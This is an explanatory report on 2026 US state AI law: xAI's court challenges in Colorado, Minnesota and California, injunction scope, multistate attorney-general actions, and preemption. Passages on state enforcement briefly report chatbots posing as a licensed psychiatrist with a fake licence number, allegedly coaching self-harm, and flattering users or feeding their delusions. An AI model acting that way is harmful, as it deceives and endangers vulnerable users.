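Companies still had to be careful about their claims while the policy statement was a draft. Section 5 applied to AI products before the proposal, and the FTC had already brought cases against companies that overstated what their AI could do. If a vendor knew its score had become less accurate but still advertised the old accuracy, it could not use the statement's draft status as a defense.

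## What did court challenges achieve, and whom did they protect?

By early December 2026, no court was known to have blocked any of the main state AI laws over a state's objection. Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, had sued California, Colorado and Minnesota. Judges refused to block the California and Minnesota laws. Colorado's attorney general temporarily agreed not to enforce his state's law, and the legislature then replaced it. Companies that had not sued gained most from the Colorado case, because the pause seems to cover everyone.

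xAI wanted a preliminary injunction in each case, which is a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while the court decides a lawsuit over it. Judges usually ask whether the challenger is likely to win in the end and whether it will suffer harm in the meantime that a later victory could not repair. They also weigh that harm against the harm to the other side, and consider the public interest.

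### xAI's case against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination was due to take effect. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company accepted that the law applied to it. It had no offices in Colorado, but it had customers there, and employers could use Grok to screen résumés. It put the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

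Two of xAI's six claims concerned free speech. It argued that the duty to prevent discrimination would force it to change Grok's answers to suit Colorado's views on racial justice, and that the duty to describe its work on bias would force it to speak on a disputed subject. The argument about disclosure seems stronger. Experts disagree about how to measure bias, so a developer's account of its efforts is less plainly factual than a calorie count. But the law covered Grok only when someone used it in a consequential decision, so it is hard to see why xAI would have had to change Grok's answers about history or politics. xAI argued that the law was so broad that it could cover a judge who used AI to list job applicants' names and grades in a spreadsheet. That may be a fair complaint about the definition, but it doesn't show that the law would have forced xAI to change the views Grok expresses.

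xAI made two more claims under the Constitution's commerce clause. The law protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so it could apply when someone from Denver sought a job in Dallas with a company that also did business in Colorado. xAI argued that a state may not directly regulate dealings that take place entirely elsewhere, a question the Supreme Court left partly open in its 2023 decision on California's pork law. It also argued that the law's burdens far outweighed its local benefits. Even if xAI was right about the job in Dallas, a court could still have upheld the law for decisions made in Colorado.

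xAI also called the law unconstitutionally vague. It asked how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether a single consumer's report would be enough to trigger the duty to notify the attorney general. State rules might have answered some of these questions, but Weiser had not yet written any.

The last claim was that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause. xAI said the 2024 law's exemption for diversity efforts meant it had to either keep Grok as it was and risk penalties or build a system designed to increase diversity and avoid them. That seems overstated, because the exemption covered only AI offered or used for the "sole purpose" of widening a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and a general-purpose chatbot could hardly qualify.

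### The Justice Department's equal-protection theory

On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join xAI in its challenge to Colorado's AI law, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. It was the first time the Department had intervened in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal-protection case that the Attorney General certifies as being of general public importance, so the Department did not need Executive Order 14365 to get into court. The judge's order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, relied on that right. The Department therefore based its case on equal protection and did not have to find a federal AI law that preempted Colorado's.

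The Equal Protection Clause binds states, not private companies, so the Justice Department had to show that Colorado was pushing companies to discriminate. It argued that the law made deployers monitor their systems' results for unequal effects, and that some disparities would inevitably appear. Deployers facing liability would then, it said, adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, and "demographic calibration" would become the standard for compliance. In its announcement, the Department also objected to the law's exemption for diversity.

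The assumption that companies would have to adjust results by race is weak, because they could often meet Colorado's duty of reasonable care by removing bad data, as the tenant-score vendor did.

The theory would also threaten much older laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the federal Fair Housing Act but warned that racial targets or quotas could raise serious constitutional questions. The Department could use that warning against a law that left companies no option but quotas, though it would be much harder to use against one that required them to look for unfair effects and take reasonable steps.

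The objection to the diversity exemption is harder to dismiss, because the state wrote a preference for diversity into the statute. The Supreme Court disapproved of such preferences in its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. But a company can widen its applicant pool by advertising in more places and then judge everyone by the same criteria. No court decided whether the exemption allowed more than this, as it would have had to do to resolve the objection.

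### Who the Colorado pause covered

On April 24, all sides in xAI's lawsuit asked the court to suspend the case and enforcement of Colorado's AI law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Lawyers and reporters described the pause differently. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), presented it as covering only xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that alleged violations during the pause would be protected from penalties and investigation, and mentioned no such limit.

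The text of the order supports the broader reading. It bars the attorney general from starting enforcement, including an investigation, over alleged violations of the 2024 law, and it does not limit this to violations by xAI. xAI's case affects only the end date, because the order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The confusion may come from the complaint, in which xAI asked the court to stop enforcement only "against xAI".

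Weiser's position was also general. According to the joint motion, quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, he did not intend to enforce the 2024 law or any replacement until he had finished writing rules. So the protection was firmer and longer than his later assurance about the summer of 2026 suggests.

The order also covers any law enacted in the 2026 session to replace the old one, and it gives xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. If Colorado adopts its rules on December 31, 2026, xAI has until January 28 to file. If the judge then rules on April 30, the attorney general cannot pursue violations that occurred up to May 14. A landlord that failed to explain a rejection in February would have broken the new law, but under the order the attorney general could not penalize it, even after May.

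Businesses were still asking Colorado for this kind of protection in October. Crenshaw urged the state to write its policy of lenient enforcement into the rules if it could not delay the duties. The order arguably gives companies more protection than that, but nobody knows when it will end.

Other companies would be unwise to treat the order in xAI's lawsuit as a settled grace period. It is a few sentences long, and the court can change it. If xAI dropped the lawsuit, the order would probably lapse, and no other company would have a say. The order also does not stop anyone from suing a landlord or employer under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law.

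It is also unclear whether another company could ask the court to enforce the order. Federal procedural rules let outsiders enforce an order that grants them relief. But in 1975 the Supreme Court wrote that outsiders cannot enforce a consent decree (a settlement that a judge turns into an order), even if the parties meant it to benefit them. A company under investigation might have to rely on xAI or the Justice Department to object on its behalf. Weiser leaves office in January 2027, but xAI sued him in his official capacity, so the order would bind his successor until a court changed it.

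### What became of the Colorado case

Colorado replaced the law on May 14, five weeks after xAI sued. The Washington Legal Foundation counted the case as the first win for the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. The Department got a pause in enforcement, but no judge found anything wrong with the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists no prevailing party in the case.

The lawsuit's effect on the legislature is hard to judge. Colorado's leaders had wanted changes for almost two years, and xAI quoted Weiser's 2025 description of the law as "really problematic". But xAI also noted that by April 9 nobody had introduced a bill in the 2026 session to amend the law. The lawsuit may have helped push legislators to act, but so would the end of the session in May and the law's start date of June 30.

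The case was still open on November 16. The docket showed no amended complaint or request for an injunction, and its only entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The state's rules were still in draft in late October, so xAI's 28-day period had not begun by then.

xAI would have to rewrite much of its complaint to attack the new law. Colorado dropped the duty of care behind most of the equal-protection claim, along with the public statements on discrimination that xAI had called compelled speech. The argument about regulating other states may survive, since the new law still protects Colorado residents.

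### xAI's case against Minnesota

Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" allows penalties of $500,000 per violation. The law dates from May 7, 2026, after 197 legislators voted for it and one against. xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the ban was due to take effect.

xAI argued that the ban violated the First Amendment by restricting speech because of its content, and that it covered too much lawful expression. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI, but it did not become a party as it had in Colorado.

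On July 29, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until the court can fully hear both sides. Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied the request two days later (*Order*, 2026). He reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. The ban took effect on August 1.

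The state used the same point to oppose a preliminary injunction. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* also argued that xAI had alleged only financial harm. Courts often regard lost money as repairable, but money lost to an unconstitutional state law can be hard to recover because states are broadly immune from damages claims.

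Frank refused the preliminary injunction on September 4. He wrote that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", as quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply", noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing these images. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then and that the judge took this into account.

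Frank did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, or even whether xAI was likely to win. He called the constitutional issues complex and promised them "full consideration", Scarcella reported for Reuters. He could still block the law permanently, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The state has asked him to dismiss the case, arguing that xAI had no right to sue and that the law is valid. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case page by the lawyer Pamela Chestek, shows that he put that request on hold on September 1.

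xAI gave notice of appeal the same day it lost, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. The appeal goes to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. In February, that court had let Minnesota keep enforcing a 2023 law against election deepfakes because the challenger, a state legislator, waited 16 months before asking for an injunction. The delay undercut the usual "sense of urgency", the chief judge wrote, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

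That precedent helps Minnesota, but xAI can answer that it waited less than three months. It can also reasonably argue that Frank should have considered xAI's chances of winning. Courts generally treat even a short loss of free-speech rights as irreparable harm, so a strong First Amendment claim can matter a lot at this stage. No ruling on the appeal was known by early December. Until the appeal is decided, Minnesota can enforce the ban against xAI and everyone else.

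### California and other challenges

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used to train it. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that xAI also raised a free-speech claim.

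Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). His ruling is more informative than the Minnesota one for companies subject to disclosure laws, because he considered the strength of xAI's legal claims. The ruling is provisional, and xAI could still win with better evidence.

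xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, to overturn the decision. In its brief, the company called it "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, might have seemed a natural ally for xAI. But in a brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that the public needs more transparency about these systems.

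| Challenge | State law | Sued | Position in early December 2026 | Did a court decide if the law was constitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Bonta | California, training-data summaries | December 2025 | Injunction refused; xAI appealed | Only a provisional view, against xAI |
| xAI v. Weiser | Colorado, algorithmic discrimination | April 2026 | Enforcement paused by agreement; law replaced | No |
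| xAI v. Ellison | Minnesota, nudification tools | July 2026 | Injunction refused; xAI appealed | No |
| State legislator's suit | Minnesota, election deepfakes | 2024 | Appeals court refused an injunction | No |

Challengers had done better in 2025, when a federal judge struck down a California law that required large online platforms to block or label election deepfakes. The judge ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling is a rare example of an existing federal law preempting a state AI law, but it offers little help to employers or landlords because Section 230 does not cover their own decisions about applicants.

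### Whether someone else's injunction protects a company

In most cases, an injunction protects only the company that won it. The Supreme Court clarified this limit in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about the president's order on birthright citizenship. It held 6–3 that federal courts probably have no power to issue "universal" injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. A court may give the people who sued complete relief, but it should not go further just to help others.

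*CASA* concerned a federal policy, but the Court's reasoning was about the powers of federal judges, so it should also apply when they block state laws. In 2024, the Court had already let Idaho enforce a law against everyone except the people who had sued.

Sometimes a court cannot help the winner of a case without helping others too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote the *CASA* opinion, gave the example of a neighbor who plays loud music. If one resident gets an order to turn it down, the whole street benefits. Most state AI laws don't work this way. Minnesota, for example, could easily leave xAI alone and still penalize a rival with the same kind of image tool. But a judge might extend an order to some of xAI's customers, because an injunction protecting only xAI might do little for it if Colorado could still penalize every employer that used Grok.

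A company can get protection without suing in its own name if it belongs to a trade association that sues for its members, or to a class that a judge has approved. It could also bring its own case and cite the earlier ruling, which would carry real weight if it came from the federal appeals court for the area. One trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and state courts do not have to follow lower federal courts on whether a state law is constitutional. A company that had not sued could therefore lose in state court over a law that a federal judge had blocked for its competitor.

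The Colorado order is an exception to this pattern because Weiser agreed to it. *CASA* limits what judges can impose on an unwilling government, but an attorney general can generally choose not to enforce a law against anyone. The Supreme Court accepted in 1986 that an agreed order can sometimes give more relief than a judge could have ordered after a trial.

### Whether a state can punish what a company did under an injunction

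An injunction may not fully protect even the company that wins it. If a higher court later reverses the injunction and upholds the law, the state could try to collect penalties for what the company did while the injunction was in force. The Supreme Court has never settled whether states can do this.

In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court came close to deciding whether a state can punish a company for what it did under a preliminary injunction. Illinois required companies to register certain takeover offers with the state. One company, MITE, got a preliminary injunction against that law and made its offer without complying. MITE had dropped the deal by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, so the justices had to consider whether Illinois could still punish it for having made the offer. The majority struck down the law on other grounds without answering that question, but Justices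 John Paul Stevens and Thurgood Marshall each wrote an opinion on it.

Stevens thought the injunction gave no lasting immunity, because a federal judge can temporarily stop a state from enforcing a law but has no power to excuse people from a law that turns out to be valid. In his view, if the injunction is lifted, the state can penalize what people did while it was in force.

Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought federal judges did have that power. He would have presumed that an injunction protects conduct permanently unless the judge made clear that it did not. Otherwise, he argued, an injunction would be of little use to people afraid of heavy penalties, because they would still have to obey the law in case the ruling was later reversed.

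Suppose a court had barred Minnesota from enforcing its ban against xAI in January, xAI had restored the banned features, and an appeals court had reversed the order in October. If Minnesota could prove 40 violations in those months, it could seek up to $20 million under Stevens's view but nothing under Marshall's. A rival with the same violations but no injunction could face up to $20 million under either view.

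Marshall's position makes more practical sense, since a company should be able to test a doubtful law without risking its business on the appeal. It also has some support in a 1920 Supreme Court case about laundry prices in Oklahoma. The Court held that a business with reasonable grounds to challenge the state's price limits should not pay penalties that built up during the lawsuit, even if it lost. But Stevens raised a serious point about judicial power, and a company cannot count on a court adopting Marshall's view. States can also write laws that rule out this defense, as Texas did in its 2021 abortion law, which allowed people to be sued even if they had relied on a court decision that was later overturned.

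Colorado's order avoids part of this uncertainty because it bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occurred during the pause, even after the pause ends. Stevens might still have doubted a judge's power to promise that, but here the attorney general, who would bring the case, made the promise too. A deployer that skipped an impact assessment in July 2026 therefore has a better defense than it would under an ordinary injunction, even if it never sued.

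## How exposed were companies to action by several states at once?

Companies that offered chatbots to the public were heavily exposed by late 2026, while employers and landlords that used AI were much less exposed. At least ten states had sued OpenAI, and 42 attorneys general had opposed Character.AI's plan to sell its users' private chats. The states relied mainly on laws that long predate chatbots, especially bans on deceiving consumers. A federal law that overrode only state AI statutes would therefore not affect most of these cases.

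### How a multistate action runs

In a multistate action, several state attorneys general investigate or sue one company together. Each state keeps its own claims under its own law, but the offices divide the work and usually negotiate as a group. In the years before 2021, attorneys general settled about 25 to 35 consumer cases a year this way, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*.

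A case can begin with a run of consumer complaints, a whistleblower or a news story. *State Attorneys General* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2024) tells companies that competitors can trigger one too. Staff from different offices compare cases on weekly calls, so one state's inquiry can spread if the practice looks nationwide. Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Troutman, adds that staff may study a company's advertising and pose as customers before they contact it. They often know what they want to prove by the time they make contact.

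A company usually hears from state attorneys general through a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents or answer questions. An attorney general can issue one before filing a lawsuit. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* notes that most other litigants lack this power. A landlord that uses a tenant score might have to produce its contract with the vendor, its test results and its notices to rejected applicants. Troutman (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York ruled in February 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with a public chatbot. Investigators may therefore also be able to demand exchanges in which the landlord's staff asked a chatbot for advice.

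A small executive committee of states often leads the case and shares what it collects with the others. Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy*, a teaching exercise, suggests that states volunteer partly because committee members may recover more of their costs and legal fees. Sharing is risky for the company because public-records laws differ, so a document that one office keeps secret may be open to the public in another. The lawyers writing for Reuters advise companies to negotiate confidentiality agreements early and to assume that some of the record will become public anyway.

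States have deadlines for suing, and a long investigation can outlast them. States may ask a company under investigation to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline while the two sides talk. If a state has ten months left when the company signs, it still has ten months when the agreement ends, even if that is two years later. A company that refuses may avoid some older claims, but it may also push the states to sue immediately.

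Most settlements are either assurances of voluntary compliance, which are written promises to the attorneys general, or consent decrees, which a judge approves and can enforce by holding the company in contempt. One state usually cannot dictate how a company operates in other states, but the company can agree to nationwide terms, and running one system is often cheaper than running several. For example, the credit reporting company Equifax agreed to change its data security nationwide after a 2017 breach.

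The states' case against Meta followed this course on an unusually large scale. Newspapers reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers. Nearly every attorney general joined an investigation that began that year, according to *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office. Twenty-nine states sued together in 2023, and others sued on their own. A trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later.

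Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit teenagers' daily use and accept an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives a higher total, perhaps because Meta also settled older claims about sharing Facebook users' data. The settlement, which still needed a judge's approval, covers 48 states. New Mexico had already won its own trial, and Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms too weak, so a company that settles with most states can still face action from those that want more.

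### From letters to lawsuits over AI

The Meta case was about social media, but attorneys general were soon applying the same approach to AI. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

By then, state attorneys general had been writing to AI companies for a year. In August 2025, 44 of them signed a letter about children's safety, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). In December, 42 wrote about chatbots that flattered users or fed their delusions. They demanded new safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The Morristown Minute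 reported that they asked for written replies by January 16, 2026. In January 2026, 35 wrote to xAI about sexual images that users had made of people without their consent. They alleged that Grok made this possible with "the click of a button", according to the *AG Chronicles* (2026) newsletter.

None of these letters created a legal duty or a penalty. But a company that receives one will struggle to argue later that it didn't know about the problem, and knowledge can make a violation more serious.

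Pennsylvania's Department of State, which licenses professionals, sued Character.AI on May 1, 2026. One of the company's chatbots had called itself a licensed psychiatrist, given a made-up Pennsylvania license number and offered to assess users' mental health. The state treated this as practicing medicine without a license. Troutman notes that regulators in almost any state could make the same claim. Kentucky also sued Character.AI.

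Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, alleging that its marketing led people to believe ChatGPT could diagnose illness. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt others or themselves, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into the product and called for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company."

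Zweifel-Keegan explains that the states sued separately because they hoped to put their cases before local juries. OpenAI may therefore have to defend itself in eight state courts. A loss in one would not decide the other cases, but it would strengthen the other states' position in settlement talks. Seven of the eight attorneys general were Republicans, so Trump's campaign against state AI laws had not dissuaded them from suing OpenAI.

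California moved even faster against OpenAI than the states had against Meta, which they investigated for about two years before suing. In August, California announced a formal investigation of an OpenAI security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 15 it sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

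| Action | States | Conduct | Law or tool | Paid by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to chatbot makers, 2025 | 44, then 42 | Harm to children and vulnerable users | Warning letters | Nothing |
| Letter to xAI, January 2026 | 35 | Sexual images made without consent | Warning letter | Nothing |
| Pennsylvania v. Character.AI, May | 1 | Chatbot posing as a psychiatrist | Medical licensing | None known |
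| Florida v. OpenAI, June | 1 | Misleading medical marketing | Consumer protection | None known |
| Suits against OpenAI, October | 8 | False safety claims, harm to minors | Mainly consumer protection | None known |
| California v. OpenAI, November | 1 | Testing models without adequate safeguards | Not confirmed | None known |
| Character.AI bankruptcy, October and November | About 40, then 42 | Plan to sell users' chats | Bankruptcy court filings | Not a claim for payment |

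Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. Two days later, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes this as a notice reserving the states' right to object, not a lawsuit. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a planned sale that included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, gave December 1 as the auction date.

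The states also questioned whether Character.AI had lawfully obtained the data behind its models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, urged the court to pause the sale until it had an answer. Bankruptcy generally makes it harder for a state to collect a penalty, because the state has to wait alongside other creditors. But a state can still seek orders to protect the public, and in this case the bankruptcy gave the states a way to influence who could buy the company's data.

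Businesses that only use software drew less attention, but some still faced state action. Massachusetts reached a settlement with a student loan company in 2025. In January 2026 New York's attorney general announced an investigation of the grocery delivery company Instacart over algorithmic pricing. California used its privacy law to begin a wider inquiry into companies that set individual prices using personal data.

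### Which claims would survive a federal preemption law

Trump's order and the main bills in Congress targeted state AI laws, but most of the cases above rely on general state laws. Every state bans unfair or deceptive practices, and Connecticut's attorney general confirmed in February 2026 guidance that these laws and anti-discrimination laws apply to AI. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today* (2026) applies to AI laws the presumption that federal law does not displace traditional state powers. That presumption should be even stronger for decades-old consumer laws.

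The House draft of June 2026 would have preempted only state laws "targeting the development of AI models". A ban on false advertising does not target development, so Arizona could still have accused OpenAI of lying about how safe ChatGPT was for teenagers. Pennsylvania's licensing claim would probably have survived too, because the state would bring the same claim against a person who pretended to be a psychiatrist. A discrimination claim against a landlord over a tenant score would probably also have survived.

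Claims about how OpenAI tests its models are more vulnerable to preemption. Some of the eight states want courts to halt advanced AI testing until the company adds safeguards, which goes further than anything in California's SB 53. OpenAI could argue that such an order regulates AI development, whatever the underlying statute is called. The states could answer that the draft blocked only laws aimed at AI, not every use of a general law. The states' reading fits the quoted words better, but a judge might hesitate to let one state stop research that Congress had tried to put under a single federal standard.

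The June draft would have given state attorneys general some power to enforce the federal rules, but Troutman reports that the US Attorney General would have had the final say. A state might therefore have kept control of a deception case but not of one about a developer's safety duties. The November House plans, which would let states keep stronger laws, posed little threat to either kind of case.

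A more broadly worded bill could block much more state action. The 1978 airline deregulation law, for example, blocked state guidelines on fare advertising. If Congress similarly barred every state law relating to AI, companies could argue that ordinary consumer protection law no longer applied to chatbots.

States had little reason to hold back until Congress passed a law. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* quotes North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, as saying after Trump's order that "[i]f Congress wants a national framework for AI, it should pass one".

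### Whether states had enforced their new AI laws

By early December 2026, no state was confirmed to have collected a penalty under any of the main new AI statutes. California's suit against OpenAI was the most likely first attempt. Some of the alleged conduct could fall under SB 53's duties on safety frameworks and incident reports. But a state can also use general consumer law against a company that misleads the public, and it is unconfirmed whether California relied on SB 53 as well.

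Arkansas and Montana used fairly recent statutes against OpenAI. Arkansas cited its law on children's and teenagers' online privacy, and Montana alleged that OpenAI had collected minors' data and precise locations without consent. But these are privacy laws, which would apply to a game or a shopping app as much as to a chatbot.

States also had few opportunities to enforce the new AI laws. The New York and Illinois frontier laws had not yet taken effect, a court order had paused enforcement in Colorado, and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools was only four months old. The Texas act had been in force since January, but the state may never announce a violation that a company fixes during the cure period.

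Under its privacy law, New Jersey sent companies letters asking them to fix problems with their notices and opt-outs. Troutman obtained the letters through public-records requests. Because a state can enforce a law through letters like these without suing, the lack of known lawsuits in Texas is weak evidence that nobody there was enforcing the AI act.

### One false notice in three states

Suppose the property company from the earlier examples rejects 1,000 applicants in each of Colorado, Texas and California. It sends them all the same notice, which states that a manager reviewed their applications. But software made every decision, and no manager reviewed any of the applications. Applicants who believe the notice may not ask for a human review, so each state could call the notice deceptive under its older consumer protection law.

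| State | Notices | Maximum per violation | Maximum total | Guaranteed cure period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 1,000 | $20,000 | $20 million | None |
| Texas | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million | None |
| California | 1,000 | $2,500 | $2.5 million | None |
| Total | 3,000 | | $32.5 million | |

The cure periods that the new AI laws offer some companies might not help this one much. In 2027 Colorado could also charge it under the revised AI law, and the attorney general could skip the 60-day cure period because the violation was knowing. Even if the company got the 60 days and corrected the notice in time, the state might still pursue the original false statement as ordinary deception. The cure period in the Texas AI act would not help either, because Texas would rely on its older law.

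The company would be very unlikely to pay $32.5 million. It could argue that writing one bad template was one mistake, and if judges counted a single violation in each state, the maximum would fall to $32,500. The states would answer that the company misled each applicant separately, and courts often count violations that way. Even then, judges can set penalties below the maximums in the table after considering the harm, the company's intent and what it can afford.

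In a settlement, the states also accept less money to avoid the cost and risk of a trial and to get changes in the company's behavior. Equifax, whose breach affected nearly 150 million people, agreed to provide $425 million for consumers and $175 million for the states, or about $4 per person. At California's rate of $2,500 per person, the total would have been about $375 billion, which no court would have expected Equifax to pay.

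Meta's $18 billion also looks smaller relative to its revenue. About $5.3 billion of it depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar terms and together paying the same amount. The remaining $12.7 billion, spread over ten years, is roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The property company might likewise find new procedures and years of reports to the states more burdensome than the penalty, especially if it has no compliance staff.

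### Private lawsuits

A settlement with the states usually does not end lawsuits by private individuals. Individuals and school districts still had thousands of cases against Meta after the August deal, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced dozens of private suits when the eight states sued.

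The main new AI laws add little to the risk of private lawsuits, because they mostly leave enforcement to state officials. But rejected tenants and job applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws, and many states' consumer laws let people sue over deceptive notices. These suits do not necessarily have to wait for a cure period that applies to the attorney general.

Preemption of state law would also leave private claims under federal law in place. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action against Workday, which sells hiring software, over alleged discrimination against applicants aged 40 and over. An employer that ignored state AI laws because it expected Congress to override them would still have to defend its hiring tool against such a claim.

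Lawyers for individuals can also use documents that become public through a state investigation. Complaints and evidence from private suits can in turn give attorneys general a reason to investigate.

### Whether states had the staff to enforce

The best argument that companies faced little risk is that attorneys general have few lawyers for the number of businesses they police. Their 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year covered every industry, from car loans to robocalls. Maryland's attorney general called joint cases a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources, according to Rabkin, Singer and Chun (2022), in *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates*.

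State attorneys general also had to divide their time between AI and other work. Colorado's attorney general filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration between January 2025 and early September 2026, according to the office's *Defending Colorado*. That is about four a month, although states share the work on many such cases. The office was also drafting its AI rules in the summer of 2026.

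Corbeels wrote in *State AI Laws* (2026) that many states had not yet funded or staffed the technical work of auditing complex AI systems. That may well be right, but Corbeels is a marketing specialist, and budgets or staff numbers would be better evidence. States can also prove that a company's notice was false without auditing its model, by comparing the notice with the company's own emails.

Large states were adding enforcement capacity by late 2026. New York, for example, launched an AI enforcement unit to protect residents' safety and privacy (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down*, 2026). In antitrust, where federal enforcement had shrunk, state offices got bigger budgets and hired former federal lawyers. In March 2026, eight states sued to block a merger of two television companies hours after federal agencies had cleared it, and won a preliminary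 injunction.

States can also bring in outside lawyers for a single case, which lets a small office join a large case without staffing all of it. Kentucky used a private firm that had helped lead litigation over opioids and social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, the attorneys general had specialist lawyers from their national association.

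A state's enforcement priorities may change when a new attorney general takes office. Before the 2026 elections, Republicans held 27 attorney general offices and Democrats held 24, counting the District of Columbia, and voters were due to decide more than 30 races, according to Troutman's *2025 State AG Year in Review* (2026). Companies cannot predict whether a new attorney general will drop a predecessor's investigation or expand it.

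Attorneys general have limited staff, which probably protects small businesses more than large ones. An attorney general with ten lawyers available can help more people by suing the maker of a popular chatbot than by checking the notices of a landlord with 200 employees. But a single complaint can start an investigation in Texas, so one unhappy applicant may be enough to draw attention to the landlord.

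## What did law firms advise companies to do in 2026?

Law firms mostly told companies to obey the state AI laws already in force, list the AI systems they used, and build compliance programs they could change later. They disagreed more about laws that had not yet taken effect. Some firms urged clients to start early and prepare to meet the strictest state's rules, while others suggested putting off expensive work until legislators finished rewriting the laws.

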